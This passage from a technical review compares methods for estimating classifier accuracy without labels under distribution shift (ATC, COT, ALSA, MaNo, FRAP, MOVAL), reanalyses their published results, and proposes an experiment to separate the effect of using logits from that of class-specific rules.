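| MNIST → SVHN | 49.52 | 17.41 | 15.96 | 15.17 |
| PACS photographs → other styles | 45.98 | 26.25 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.86 | 4.90 | 4.71 | 3.07 |
| iWildCam | 7.15 | 7.92 | 9.13 | 7.72 |

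Roschewitz and Glocker report that the version with a separate limit for each class cut ATC's error by a median of 30%. With a single limit for all classes, the median reduction was about 17%, calculated from their figures. When they also fitted ATC's temperature and threshold separately for each class, adding the distance check cut the error by a median of 13%.

The check made ATC worse on iWildCam, where the distance limit was unreliable because some classes were missing from the validation set. The paper also warns that the check may reject too many correct predictions under a very large shift such as PACS. It favors a low estimate that triggers an unnecessary inspection over a high one that hides a failure. But large and variable underestimates could still lead someone to pick the wrong hospital when choosing which of several to inspect.

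COT had a lower error than the distance methods on PACS using only softmax outputs and its assumption about the labels, so extra information from the representation isn't always more useful than a good assumption. The distance check also can't detect feature overlap, because an unfamiliar input whose representation matches a training example has a distance close to zero.

The distance check can also be added to other estimators. Generalised disagreement equality trains two networks from different random starting points and estimates accuracy as the share of inputs on which they agree. Adding the check reduced its error by a median of 13%. The method requires the two networks to make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same data may well make the same ones.

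### Adding a foundation model

FRAP, the method by Li and colleagues that uses a second, general-purpose model, brings in information from a much larger training set. The second model is CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on images paired with text. It scores an image by how well it matches the name of each class. FRAP then works as follows:

1. Turn the second model's scores into probabilities, with the temperature that makes them most similar to the classifier's probabilities on the target data.
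2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and add up the products.
4. Count the prediction as correct if this score is above a threshold, which matches the accuracy on the validation set as in ATC.

Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. If the second model gives 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.65. If it gives 0.3 and 0.7, the score drops to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.6, FRAP counts the prediction as correct in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the classifier's logits are the same in both.

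FRAP had an average MAE of 6.53 percentage points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP over 18 test settings. COTT, the thresholded version of COT, was the best baseline at 6.72. FRAP with CLIP had the lowest error in six settings.

The small lead of FRAP with CLIP over COTT comes entirely from the CIFAR datasets. Over the other 14 settings, the published errors average 6.91 for FRAP with CLIP and 5.22 for COTT. One of the four CIFAR settings is the standard CIFAR-100 test set, which isn't shifted. Every baseline misses the accuracy there by more than 10 points, which suggests that the validation data differed from the test data, perhaps because the network had trained on the validation data. Without this setting, COTT would be ahead, with an average error of 6.36 against 6.68 for FRAP with CLIP.

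Li and colleagues also tested how much the second model contributes. Replacing it with random probabilities raised the average error only to 8.10, slightly below ATC's 8.45, so much of FRAP's performance comes from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold. Without the threshold, the error with CLIP was 10.04. Treating the second model's predictions as the true labels gave errors of 10.32 with CLIP and 9.21 with SigLIP. On satellite images, this approach was off by about 41 points with either model.

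The best average, 5.65, came from FRAP with SigLIP at a fixed temperature instead of one fitted to the target data. Matching the second model's confidence to that of a classifier that may be overconfident can therefore make the estimate worse. With CLIP, fixing the temperature made almost no difference (6.61).

FRAP requires the second model to be right often enough on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. A model trained on both alphabets might recognise Cyrillic from a whole page, but it could not identify the alphabet from a single letter shaped like B.

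Li and colleagues did not compare FRAP with ALSA, MaNo or the energy-based MDE, so their results don't show whether using a second model improves an accuracy estimate more than making better use of the classifier's own logits does.

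## How closely the estimates follow accuracy under each kind of shift

The main evidence for ALSA and MaNo comes from the papers that introduced them. ALSA's estimates had the lowest error on Amazon reviews, Waterbirds, MNIST-M and Office-31, but ATC or COT did better on corrupted CIFAR images and on ImageNetV2. MaNo's scores followed accuracy very closely on corrupted images, as COT's did. MaNo's lead over average confidence was larger when the style of the images changed.

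### The two sets of experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Waterbirds and Office-31, a small convolutional network on MNIST, and four graph networks on the citation data. For Amazon reviews, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. For ImageNet, they used ready-made AlexNet, MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet-B0 networks.

The experiments compared ALSA with average confidence, DoC, reweighting, COT and the entropy version of ATC, using temperature scaling before every method except ALSA. The CIFAR and MNIST networks were deliberately trained on unequal numbers of examples per class, which may have hurt some estimators more than others.

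Xie and colleagues trained three related networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and the wider WRN-50-2) and compared MaNo with eleven baselines, including average confidence, ATC, COT, the nuclear norm and MDE, on twelve benchmarks. They fitted a line and computed its R-squared, their main measure, on the same test sets, so R-squared here measures how linear the relationship is, not how far off an estimate would be on new data.

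The table gives the MAE that Liu and colleagues found, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets. The ALSA column is for the Gaussian version, and the last row is the average over the four graph networks.

| Kind of shift | Test data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10C | 6.57 (6.84) | 2.28 (2.95) | 3.18 (1.89) | 4.18 (6.03) |
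| Corruption | CIFAR-100C | 9.46 (7.80) | 3.85 (3.98) | 2.41 (1.88) | 6.56 (7.45) |
| Corruption | MNIST-M | 13.27 (3.54) | 13.63 (3.45) | 4.96 (2.52) | 3.09 (1.73) |
| Data collected again | CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 (0.95) | 1.27 (0.78) | 3.02 (0.89) | 1.22 (1.97) |
| Data collected again | CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 (0.21) | 4.59 (0.66) | 6.20 (0.21) | 4.19 (0.66) |
| Data collected again | ImageNetV2 | 3.63 (2.59) | 0.75 (0.54) | 9.57 (4.63) | 3.22 (2.05) |
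| Subpopulation | Amazon reviews, set 1 | 3.70 (2.66) | 5.90 (7.66) | 3.39 (2.47) | 0.97 (0.91) |
| Subpopulation | Amazon reviews, set 2 | 4.19 (2.82) | 5.82 (7.91) | 4.18 (2.76) | 1.17 (0.60) |
| Subpopulation | Waterbirds | 0.78 (0.93) | 1.55 (0.44) | 0.97 (1.11) | 0.54 (0.30) |
| Domain | Office-31 | 38.67 (15.29) | 41.55 (33.25) | 11.40 (6.44) | 7.77 (3.32) |
| Time | Citation network | 9.06 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

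Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the standard deviations. On CIFAR-10.1, for example, ALSA's average error over three runs was 1.22 points, with a standard deviation of 1.97, so its lead of 0.05 points over ATC is too small to show that it estimates accuracy better. If 1.97 is the ordinary standard deviation of the three errors, one estimate must have been off by about 3.5 points and the other two by about 0.1.

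The standard deviations may also make the comparisons look noisier than they are. The estimators were presumably all tested on the same trained networks, so a run-by-run comparison could show one consistently ahead of another even when the ranges around their averages overlap. On the corrupted images, the spread probably also includes differences between mild and severe corruptions. Liu and colleagues don't publish the individual errors, so readers can't check either possibility.

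### Corruptions

On corrupted CIFAR images, softmax methods estimated accuracy better than ALSA on average. ATC's error was about half of ALSA's on CIFAR-10C, and COT's was just over a third of ALSA's on CIFAR-100C. ALSA's estimates generally stayed close to the true accuracy even when it had fallen by more than 30 points, except under the most extreme corruptions.

ATC also did well in Li and colleagues' experiments for their tool MOVAL. They tested 197 shifts, using corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and seven collections of skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. Averaged over the three tasks, ATC's MAE was 4.38 points, compared with 7.33 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.40 for DoC.

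MNIST-M, a different kind of corruption, blends handwritten digits with patches of colour photographs, so the network sees backgrounds that were not in its training data. The accuracy estimates from average confidence and ATC were both off by more than 13 points, while ALSA's were off by about 3. COT, which uses only softmax probabilities, had an error of 4.96 points, achieving about four fifths of ALSA's improvement over average confidence.

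Averaged over four corrupted data sets and three networks, R-squared was 0.99 for both MaNo and COT, 0.98 for the nuclear norm, and 0.88 for average confidence. MaNo applies softmax to these data sets, so its high R-squared here is not evidence for using raw logits.

Xie and colleagues also report MAE after fitting the line on 90% of a benchmark's test sets and using it to estimate accuracy on the rest. MaNo's MAE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was then 0.42 points, a tenth of ALSA's 4.18. But MaNo's line used the labels of most of the corrupted test sets, whereas ALSA used none. Fitting a line makes a big difference to other estimators too. COT's MAE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.66 with a fitted line, compared with 3.18 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used COT's estimate directly. Some of this difference may come from differences between the networks.

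With fitted lines, MaNo also had the lowest MAE on corrupted TinyImageNet (0.92) and ImageNet (1.05). COT's errors were 1.41 and 1.69, and those of average confidence were about 3.3 on both. (The published CIFAR-100 figures mostly repeat those for CIFAR-10, so they are probably a copying error.)

### Data collected again

Average confidence, DoC, reweighting, ATC, COT and the Gaussian version of ALSA all have errors about 3 points higher on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1. The exponential version of ALSA is the exception, with an error of 2.83 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10.2.

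A simple explanation is that the networks were about 3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 and that each estimator gave nearly the same figure for both test sets. Estimates that were too high on CIFAR-10.1 would then be about 3 points further off on CIFAR-10.2. The exponential version would have been almost 3 points too low on CIFAR-10.1 and nearly right on CIFAR-10.2 by luck. Knowing whether the estimates were too high or too low would settle the matter, but Liu and colleagues don't report this.

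On ImageNetV2, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 0.75 points, ALSA's by 3.22 and COT's by 9.57. COT's estimates must have been mostly too low, because they are never higher than average confidence, which was off by only 3.63 points.

ALSA fell furthest behind the best softmax method on CIFAR-100C and ImageNetV2, which have the most classes (100 and 1,000). This may be because the validation set is too small to show where in a large logit space the classifier is right. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since ALSA did very well on the citation network, which has 40 classes.

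Xie and colleagues tested re-collected photographs only with corruptions added. They fitted a line on corrupted ImageNet photographs and applied it to ImageNetV2 photographs with ten unfamiliar corruptions, such as warping. MaNo's scores stayed close to the line, while the average confidence scores formed two separate trends.

### Changes in subpopulations

ALSA's results are most convincing on the Amazon reviews. Its errors on the two test sets were 0.97 and 1.17 points, compared with 2.14 and 2.65 for reweighting, the best competing method. The exponential version did about as well (0.99 and 1.43) and varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.39. ATC's errors averaged almost 6 points, with standard deviations of almost 8, so at least one of its runs probably had a very large error.

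On Waterbirds, ALSA's lead has little practical value because every estimator came within 1.6 points of the true accuracy. Reweighting was off by 0.74 points and ALSA by 0.54.

Xie and colleagues tested MaNo on four benchmarks built from the ImageNet class hierarchy, in which the test images show new kinds of animal or object within familiar classes. MaNo's average R-squared was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the nuclear norm, 0.96 for COT and 0.84 for average confidence.

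However, these benchmarks combine a change in subpopulation with image corruption, because their test images come from the corrupted version of ImageNet. Each point on the fitted line is one type and severity of corruption. If the change in subpopulation is the same for every point, a score can get a high R-squared just by following the severity of the corruption. The results therefore give little evidence about whether MaNo detects a change in subpopulation without corruption.

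### Changes of domain

Softmax methods had their largest errors on Office-31, where average confidence was off by 38.67 points and ATC by 41.55. COT's error was much lower at 11.40, and ALSA's was lower still at 7.77. The 3.63-point gap between COT and ALSA is smaller than COT's standard deviation of 6.44.

MaNo's lead over average confidence was also largest under this kind of shift. On PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and RxRx1-WILDS, its R-squared averaged 0.91, compared with 0.88 for COT, 0.76 for the nuclear norm, 0.70 for average confidence and 0.56 for ATC.

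These averages come from few test sets. The rank correlations that Xie and colleagues report for PACS and Office-Home are consistent with twelve points per dataset, which is the number of ways to train on one of four domains and test on another. For RxRx1-WILDS, every rank correlation is either 0.5 or 1, the only positive values possible with three points. A straight line can easily fit three points well by chance.

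Even with twelve points, the 95% confidence interval for MaNo's R-squared of 0.827 with ResNet18 on PACS is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. Its small lead over COT there could easily be due to chance.

Other methods also had lower MAEs than MaNo on these data sets. With fitted lines, MaNo's MAE on Office-Home was 3.07 points, compared with 1.82 for average confidence and 1.24 for COT, even though MaNo had the highest R-squared. On DomainNet, MaNo (4.63) and average confidence (4.56) were almost equal. But if Office-Home has only twelve test sets, the 10% that Xie and colleagues held out was one or two of them, so the Office-Home errors are unreliable too.

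### Changes over time and shifts in graphs

On the citation network, ALSA had an average error of 1.30 points, compared with 9.06 for average confidence. Most of that gap comes from GIN, one of the four graph networks, where average confidence was off by 30.09 points. On the other three, average confidence was off by about 2.1 points and ALSA by about 1.0.

Average confidence probably began to fail on GIN before the data shifted. DoC missed by only 5.86 points. Its estimate differs from average confidence by exactly the gap between confidence and accuracy on the validation set, so that gap must have averaged at least 24 points. Temperature scaling should have almost removed it. The comparison on GIN therefore shows that average confidence fails when calibration fails on source data, which users could have seen from the validation labels.

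ALSA's low correlation with accuracy (0.46, against 0.85 for average confidence) was also on GIN. Its estimates were at roughly the right level but followed the changes from year to year poorly. Guessing the average of the true accuracies every year would have given smaller squared errors. The test papers cover only six years, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

ATC had the opposite problem. For a network called SAGE, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy but missed by 25.31 points.

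The 2026 study *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* found a similarly large error on a different graph. It tested STAC, a method that recalibrates a graph network without target labels. STAC works in three steps:

1. Estimate accuracy with ATC.
2. Make small random changes to the graph several times, and use the share of predictions that agree as another estimate.
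3. Take the lower estimate, and choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal to it.

The study added noise to the node features of five real graphs. On one of them, amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%. STAC takes the lower of two estimates, so both must have been at least 81%. Recalibrating to the wrong accuracy raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.432.

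Average confidence would have estimated accuracy much better on this graph. Its error would have been at most 8.5 points given the original ECE, and at most 7.5 points with a temperature fitted on source data, which gave an ECE of 0.075.

The method worked better on simulated graphs. In one test with noisy features, it reduced the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, while a temperature fitted on source data reduced it only to 0.191. On the real graphs, a single temperature chosen with target labels reduced the ECE to 0.024 or less in every case. The study concludes that a reliable estimate of accuracy without labels is what's missing, but it didn't test whether ALSA or MaNo could provide one.

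### Newer image networks

MaNo's advantage over average confidence mostly disappears with newer networks. Xie and colleagues repeated their tests on six data sets with a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. With ConvNeXt, average confidence had a higher R-squared than MaNo on all six data sets. With the vision transformer, MaNo had the higher R-squared on five, but never by more than 0.03.

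R-squared averaged 0.918 for average confidence and 0.910 for MaNo over the twelve combinations. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MaNo is better on average. Their table lists an average of 0.961 for average confidence on CIFAR-100, but the figures for the two networks average 0.980. The published 0.961 appears to be copied from CIFAR-10.

This makes it doubtful that average confidence is generally a poor guide to accuracy. Its weak results with ResNets may be partly due to how those networks behave under shift. MDE was much less stable, with an R-squared below 0.05 for ConvNeXt on three of the six data sets.

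### Later tests and missing comparisons

A 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues gives MaNo a less favourable result. It compares twelve scores on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It also includes ImageNet photographs with simulated 3D effects, such as fog that thickens with distance. The average R-squared values for six of the scores were:

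- nuclear norm: 0.984
- COT: 0.971
- ATC: 0.891
- MaNo: 0.882
- average confidence: 0.863
- average energy: 0.795

The top two scores, the nuclear norm and COT, use softmax probabilities and depend on how the predictions are spread over the classes. Including this spread mattered most for ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where R-squared was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.957 for COT, but only 0.543 for average confidence and 0.391 for MaNo. ATC did best on the 3D effects, with an R-squared of 0.985.

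The benchmark isn't fully independent, because Weijian Deng helped develop both MaNo and the nuclear norm method. It also describes the version of MaNo that can use the polynomial on ImageNet, so the lower scores may be partly due to a different normalisation.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank many models on the same test set. On six ImageNet test sets, the average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.942 for ATC, 0.935 for the nuclear norm, 0.809 for average confidence, 0.801 for MaNo and 0.290 for average energy. The poor result for energy is unsurprising, since training doesn't make the overall level of the logits comparable across networks.

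ALSA's published results all appear to come from Liu and colleagues themselves. They didn't compare it with MaNo, the nuclear norm or an energy score, although all three were available by 2024. The nuclear norm is the most important omission because it is a strong softmax method that doesn't need ALSA's thousands of fitted parameters, though it does need a line fitted on labelled test sets.

COT is the strongest baseline that both papers share. ALSA had a lower MAE than COT on eight of the ten image and text test sets, and MaNo had a higher R-squared than COT on most of its benchmarks. But the papers used different networks, training data and measures, so these results can't show which logit method is better. A direct comparison would have to run ALSA and MaNo on the same networks and report MAE and correlation for each, with and without a line fitted on labelled target sets.

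## Whether the gain comes from logits or from treating classes separately

Unlike most of the estimators it was compared with, ALSA works on logits and can learn to treat the same confidence differently for different classes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, average confidence, DoC, reweighting and ATC each applied one rule to all classes. Either difference could explain why ALSA often beat them.

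Liu and colleagues give both explanations. They blame softmax for losing information, but attribute ALSA's success on the citation network to its ability to detect differences in performance between classes.

### A rule for each predicted class

Suppose a two-class classifier makes every prediction with 95% confidence. On the validation set, it is right 99% of the time when it predicts class A and 70% of the time when it predicts class B. If it predicts the two classes equally often, its accuracy is 84.5%, and a single correction for all classes lowers the estimated accuracy from 95% to 84.5%.

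On the target data, 90% of the predictions are B. If predictions of each class are right as often as before, the true accuracy is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.9%. The single rule still gives 84.5% because every confidence is still 0.95. A separate rule for each predicted class gives 72.9%, and it needs only the confidence and the predicted class, both of which softmax preserves.

ALSA can learn the same rule. The direction of a logit vector shows which class has the largest logit, so anchors can have a total influence of 4.6 on predictions of A and 0.85 on predictions of B. The sigmoid turns these totals into 99% and 70%.

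*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues for judging confidence separately for each predicted class. A patient diagnosed by a model with a confidence of 0.6 wants to know how often that particular diagnosis is right at that confidence. This could be quite different from the success rate over all diagnoses made with a confidence of 0.6.

However, a separate rule for each class can make the estimate worse if the classes become more or less common. Suppose the validation set above contained 1,000 predictions of each class. The classifier correctly labelled 990 of the 1,290 inputs that belonged to A (77%) and 700 of the 710 that belonged to B (99%). If 90% of the target inputs belong to B and these rates hold, the accuracy is 96.4%. About 91% of the predictions are then B, so the separate rules estimate 72.6%, which is further from the true value than the single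 rule's 84.5%. Anchors fitted to the same validation set would have the same problem.

### Imbalanced training data

Liu and colleagues made the classes in their CIFAR and MNIST training data unequal in size to reflect real-world conditions. The ratio of the rarest class to the most common was 1:3 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For MNIST it was 1:100, so the rarest digit made up about 0.2% of the training data and the most common about 20%.

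Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* that when training data are imbalanced, the same confidence tends to correspond to different accuracy for different classes. A classifier trained on such data often mistakes a rare class for a common one, but seldom the reverse. It is therefore overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single correction that lowers every confidence makes the underconfidence worse.

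The imbalance may also have hurt COT, which uses the predicted classes but assumes label proportions stay the same. If COT took its proportions from the imbalanced MNIST data and the target digits were evenly distributed across classes, it would have estimated a 27% error for a perfect classifier.

ALSA's results fit this explanation only partly. It did much better than the single-rule methods on MNIST-M, where the imbalance was greatest, and worse than ATC on ImageNetV2, where the networks were ready-made. But it also did worse than ATC on the corrupted CIFAR images, despite the imbalanced training. These datasets differ in many other ways, such as the number of classes, so the pattern is weak evidence.

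### How MOVAL treats classes separately

MOVAL, the tool by Li and colleagues, fits separate parameters for each predicted class. It does this with three familiar methods:

- **Temperature scaling:** each class gets the temperature at which the average confidence of its validation predictions equals their accuracy.
- **DoC:** each class gets its own correction, which is the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy of its validation predictions.
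- **ATC:** each class gets its own threshold, set so that the share of its validation predictions above the threshold equals their accuracy.

The table applies the first two methods to the example in which 90% of the target predictions are B.

| Method | Predictions of A | Predictions of B | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | *T* = 1.74, confidence 0.845 | *T* = 1.74, confidence 0.845 | 84.5% |
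| Temperature per class | *T* = 0.64, confidence 0.99 | *T* = 3.48, confidence 0.70 | 72.9% |
| DoC per class | add 4 points | subtract 25 points | 72.9% |

MOVAL can apply each method to four scores: confidence, entropy, Doctor, and the energy score with its sign reversed. Doctor is 1 − 1/Σₖ *p*ₖ², which is zero when one class has probability 1 and falls as the probability spreads over more classes. Only the energy score changes when the same constant is added to every logit, so comparing it with the other three gives some indication of whether logits help once each class has its own rule.

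MOVAL can also average three calibrated estimators into an ensemble. To estimate accuracy, two of them apply temperature scaling and then ATC, one to confidence and the other to entropy, and the third applies ATC to energy. All three fit separate parameters for each class.

### MOVAL's results

Li and colleagues report 6,572 test settings, but most do not involve estimating a classifier's accuracy. They combined 449 shifted datasets with five performance measures, then repeated many of the tests with less validation data or other training methods. Only 197 of the datasets are for classification: 190 sets of corrupted CIFAR images and the seven skin-lesion collections. The training data for the CIFAR classifiers had a class ratio of 1:100.

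The table shows the MAE for accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the 197 datasets and the four scores.

| Method | One rule | Rule per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Averaged equally over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and skin lesions, the ensemble's error was 3.09 points, against 4.86 for the best existing method, which was temperature scaling followed by ATC on confidence with one rule for all classes. Fitting this method separately for each class reduces its error to about 3.23, roughly nine tenths of the ensemble's improvement. Most of the gain is therefore available from the confidence and the predicted class alone. The ensemble's remaining lead may be overstated, because Li and colleagues describe it as a combination of the best methods and may have chosen those methods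 using the test results.

Using separate rules for each class helped even more in segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel of a medical scan. Nearly all pixels are background, so a rule fitted to overall accuracy hardly reflects the organ or lesion. Li and colleagues estimated the F1-score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Separate rules cut the average error from 12.88 to 4.73 points on two-dimensional scans and from 15.41 to 4.69 on three-dimensional ones.

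The evidence from real shifts in classification is weaker. In the 2022 study, which used only softmax confidence, separate thresholds reduced ATC's error from 4.6 to 2.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On six collections of skin-lesion photographs, the error fell from 7.1 to 5.8, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The 2022 study also tested vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds an offset. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its error was 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 for class-specific temperature scaling. But vector scaling doesn't isolate the benefit of treating classes separately, because it also depends on the overall level of the logits. If the factors differ, adding the same constant to every logit changes the result.

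### Confidence against energy

Li and colleagues' full tables allow a more direct comparison. The figures below are MAEs of the accuracy estimates, and "scaled ATC" means temperature scaling followed by ATC. In the last two rows, the target data contain only the two classes that were rarest in training.

| Target data | Rule | ATC, confidence | ATC, energy | Scaled ATC, confidence | Scaled ATC, energy |
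|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | One | 4.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| | Per class | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | One | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| | Per class | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Skin lesions | One | 8.3 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| | Per class | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, two rarest classes | One | 23.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| | Per class | 15.7 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 10.5 |

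Using a separate rule for each class reduced the error in 15 of the 16 comparisons, while replacing confidence with energy reduced it in only nine. Energy usually did better than confidence with plain ATC, but after temperature scaling, confidence did better on all three main datasets. Confidence with separate rules had the lowest error on each of those three.

Energy's best result is on the two rarest classes. With plain ATC, using separate rules for each class lowered the error of confidence from 23.1 to 15.7, and switching to energy lowered it further to 11.2. Entropy and Doctor did only slightly better than confidence, with errors of 14.7 and 15.2. The common level of the logits may have helped energy here, but energy also expresses the gaps between logits differently from the other scores, so this result doesn't show which difference caused the improvement.

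None of the methods did well on these two classes. The target data contained no images from the other eight classes, so every prediction of one of those eight was wrong. The validation set contained all ten classes, so it could not reveal this.

Segmentation with two classes, background and either lesion or organ, gives a cleaner comparison because ATC gives the same estimate with confidence, entropy and Doctor, and only energy can differ. On brain scans from 12 other scanners, ATC's error in estimating the F1-score was 40.5 points with confidence and 54.0 with energy when both classes shared one rule. With a separate rule for each class, the errors were 28.8 and 28.7. On prostate scans from five other sources, the errors were 5.2 and 21.1 with a shared rule, and 2.7 for both scores with separate rules.

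The pattern is similar for heart scans, which have more than two classes. With one rule for all classes, ATC's error in estimating sensitivity (the share of an organ's pixels that the model finds) on scans from other sites was 2.9 using confidence and 13.7 using energy. With a separate rule for each class, the error rose slightly to 3.6 using confidence and fell to 4.0 using energy.

The one large exception in energy's favour is on the brain scans, where its error with scaled ATC and separate rules was 16.8 points, against 28.8 for confidence. But this advantage largely disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the network in four other ways. Energy's error then ranged from 2.3 points below confidence's to 3.4 points above it.

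### When separate rules fail

Treating classes separately can also increase the estimation error. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two methods that compensate for class imbalance. One enforces a larger margin for rare classes, and the other gives their examples more weight late in training. When ATC used confidence, separate thresholds for each class raised its error from 4.5 to 6.4 points with one method and from 5.9 to 6.7 with the other. Li and colleagues think that compensating for imbalance makes the pattern of mistakes between classes change more when the data shift.

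The problem mostly went away when the eight most frequently predicted classes shared one threshold and the remaining two shared another, with errors of 4.7 and 5.7 points. Energy was much less reliable. After training with larger margins for rare classes, its error was 26.4 points with one rule and 23.1 with separate rules.

Fitting a rule for each class also takes more validation data. MOVAL's ensemble had an error of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 validation images and 2.9 with 600 (about 60 per class). With 90 images, the error rose to 4.6, or 3.9 when pairs of classes shared their parameters.

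MOVAL also assumes that each class's correction carries over from the source to the target data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes a lack of class-wise calibration methods designed for covariate shift.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

ALSA and class-specific ATC have not been compared on the same classifiers. Liu and colleagues did not include a class-specific baseline or fit their anchors to softmax outputs. Li and colleagues did not test ALSA and left COT for future work.

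A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. It would fit ALSA's anchors to four versions of the same classifier's outputs:

| | Classes visible | Classes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | ALSA as published | Logits sorted from largest to smallest |
| Log-probabilities | Logarithms of the softmax probabilities | The same logarithms, sorted |

Sorting the logits keeps their values but removes the information about which class each belongs to. If sorting removes ALSA's lead over ATC, the lead comes from treating classes differently. Log-probabilities lack the logits' common level, so if anchors on log-probabilities do as well as anchors on logits, ALSA's performance doesn't depend on that level.

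Cosine distance complicates the second comparison. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a different constant from each input's logits, which removes the common level but also changes the angles between the vectors. A fairer test would also fit anchors to the logits and to the centred logits using Euclidean distance, so that the two versions differ only in whether the common level contributes to the distance.

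The experiment should test ATC on confidence, both with one threshold and with a threshold per class. If class-specific ATC matches ALSA, ten thresholds can replace the 36,000 parameters that ALSA used for CIFAR-10. To test MOVAL's energy results, another version of ATC could use the average negative log-probability over all classes, which equals the reversed energy of the centred logits. If this score did as well as energy on the two rarest classes, energy's advantage there would not come from the logits' common level, which centring removes.

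Each comparison needs classifiers trained on both balanced and imbalanced data, with several training runs of each. If the gain comes from treating classes separately, ALSA's lead over single-rule ATC should shrink when the training data are balanced, and class-specific ATC should close most of the gap when they are imbalanced. If the gain comes from logits, anchors on logits should beat anchors on log-probabilities in both cases. The code for ALSA and MOVAL is public and the anchors are quick to fit, so most of the work would be training the classifiers.
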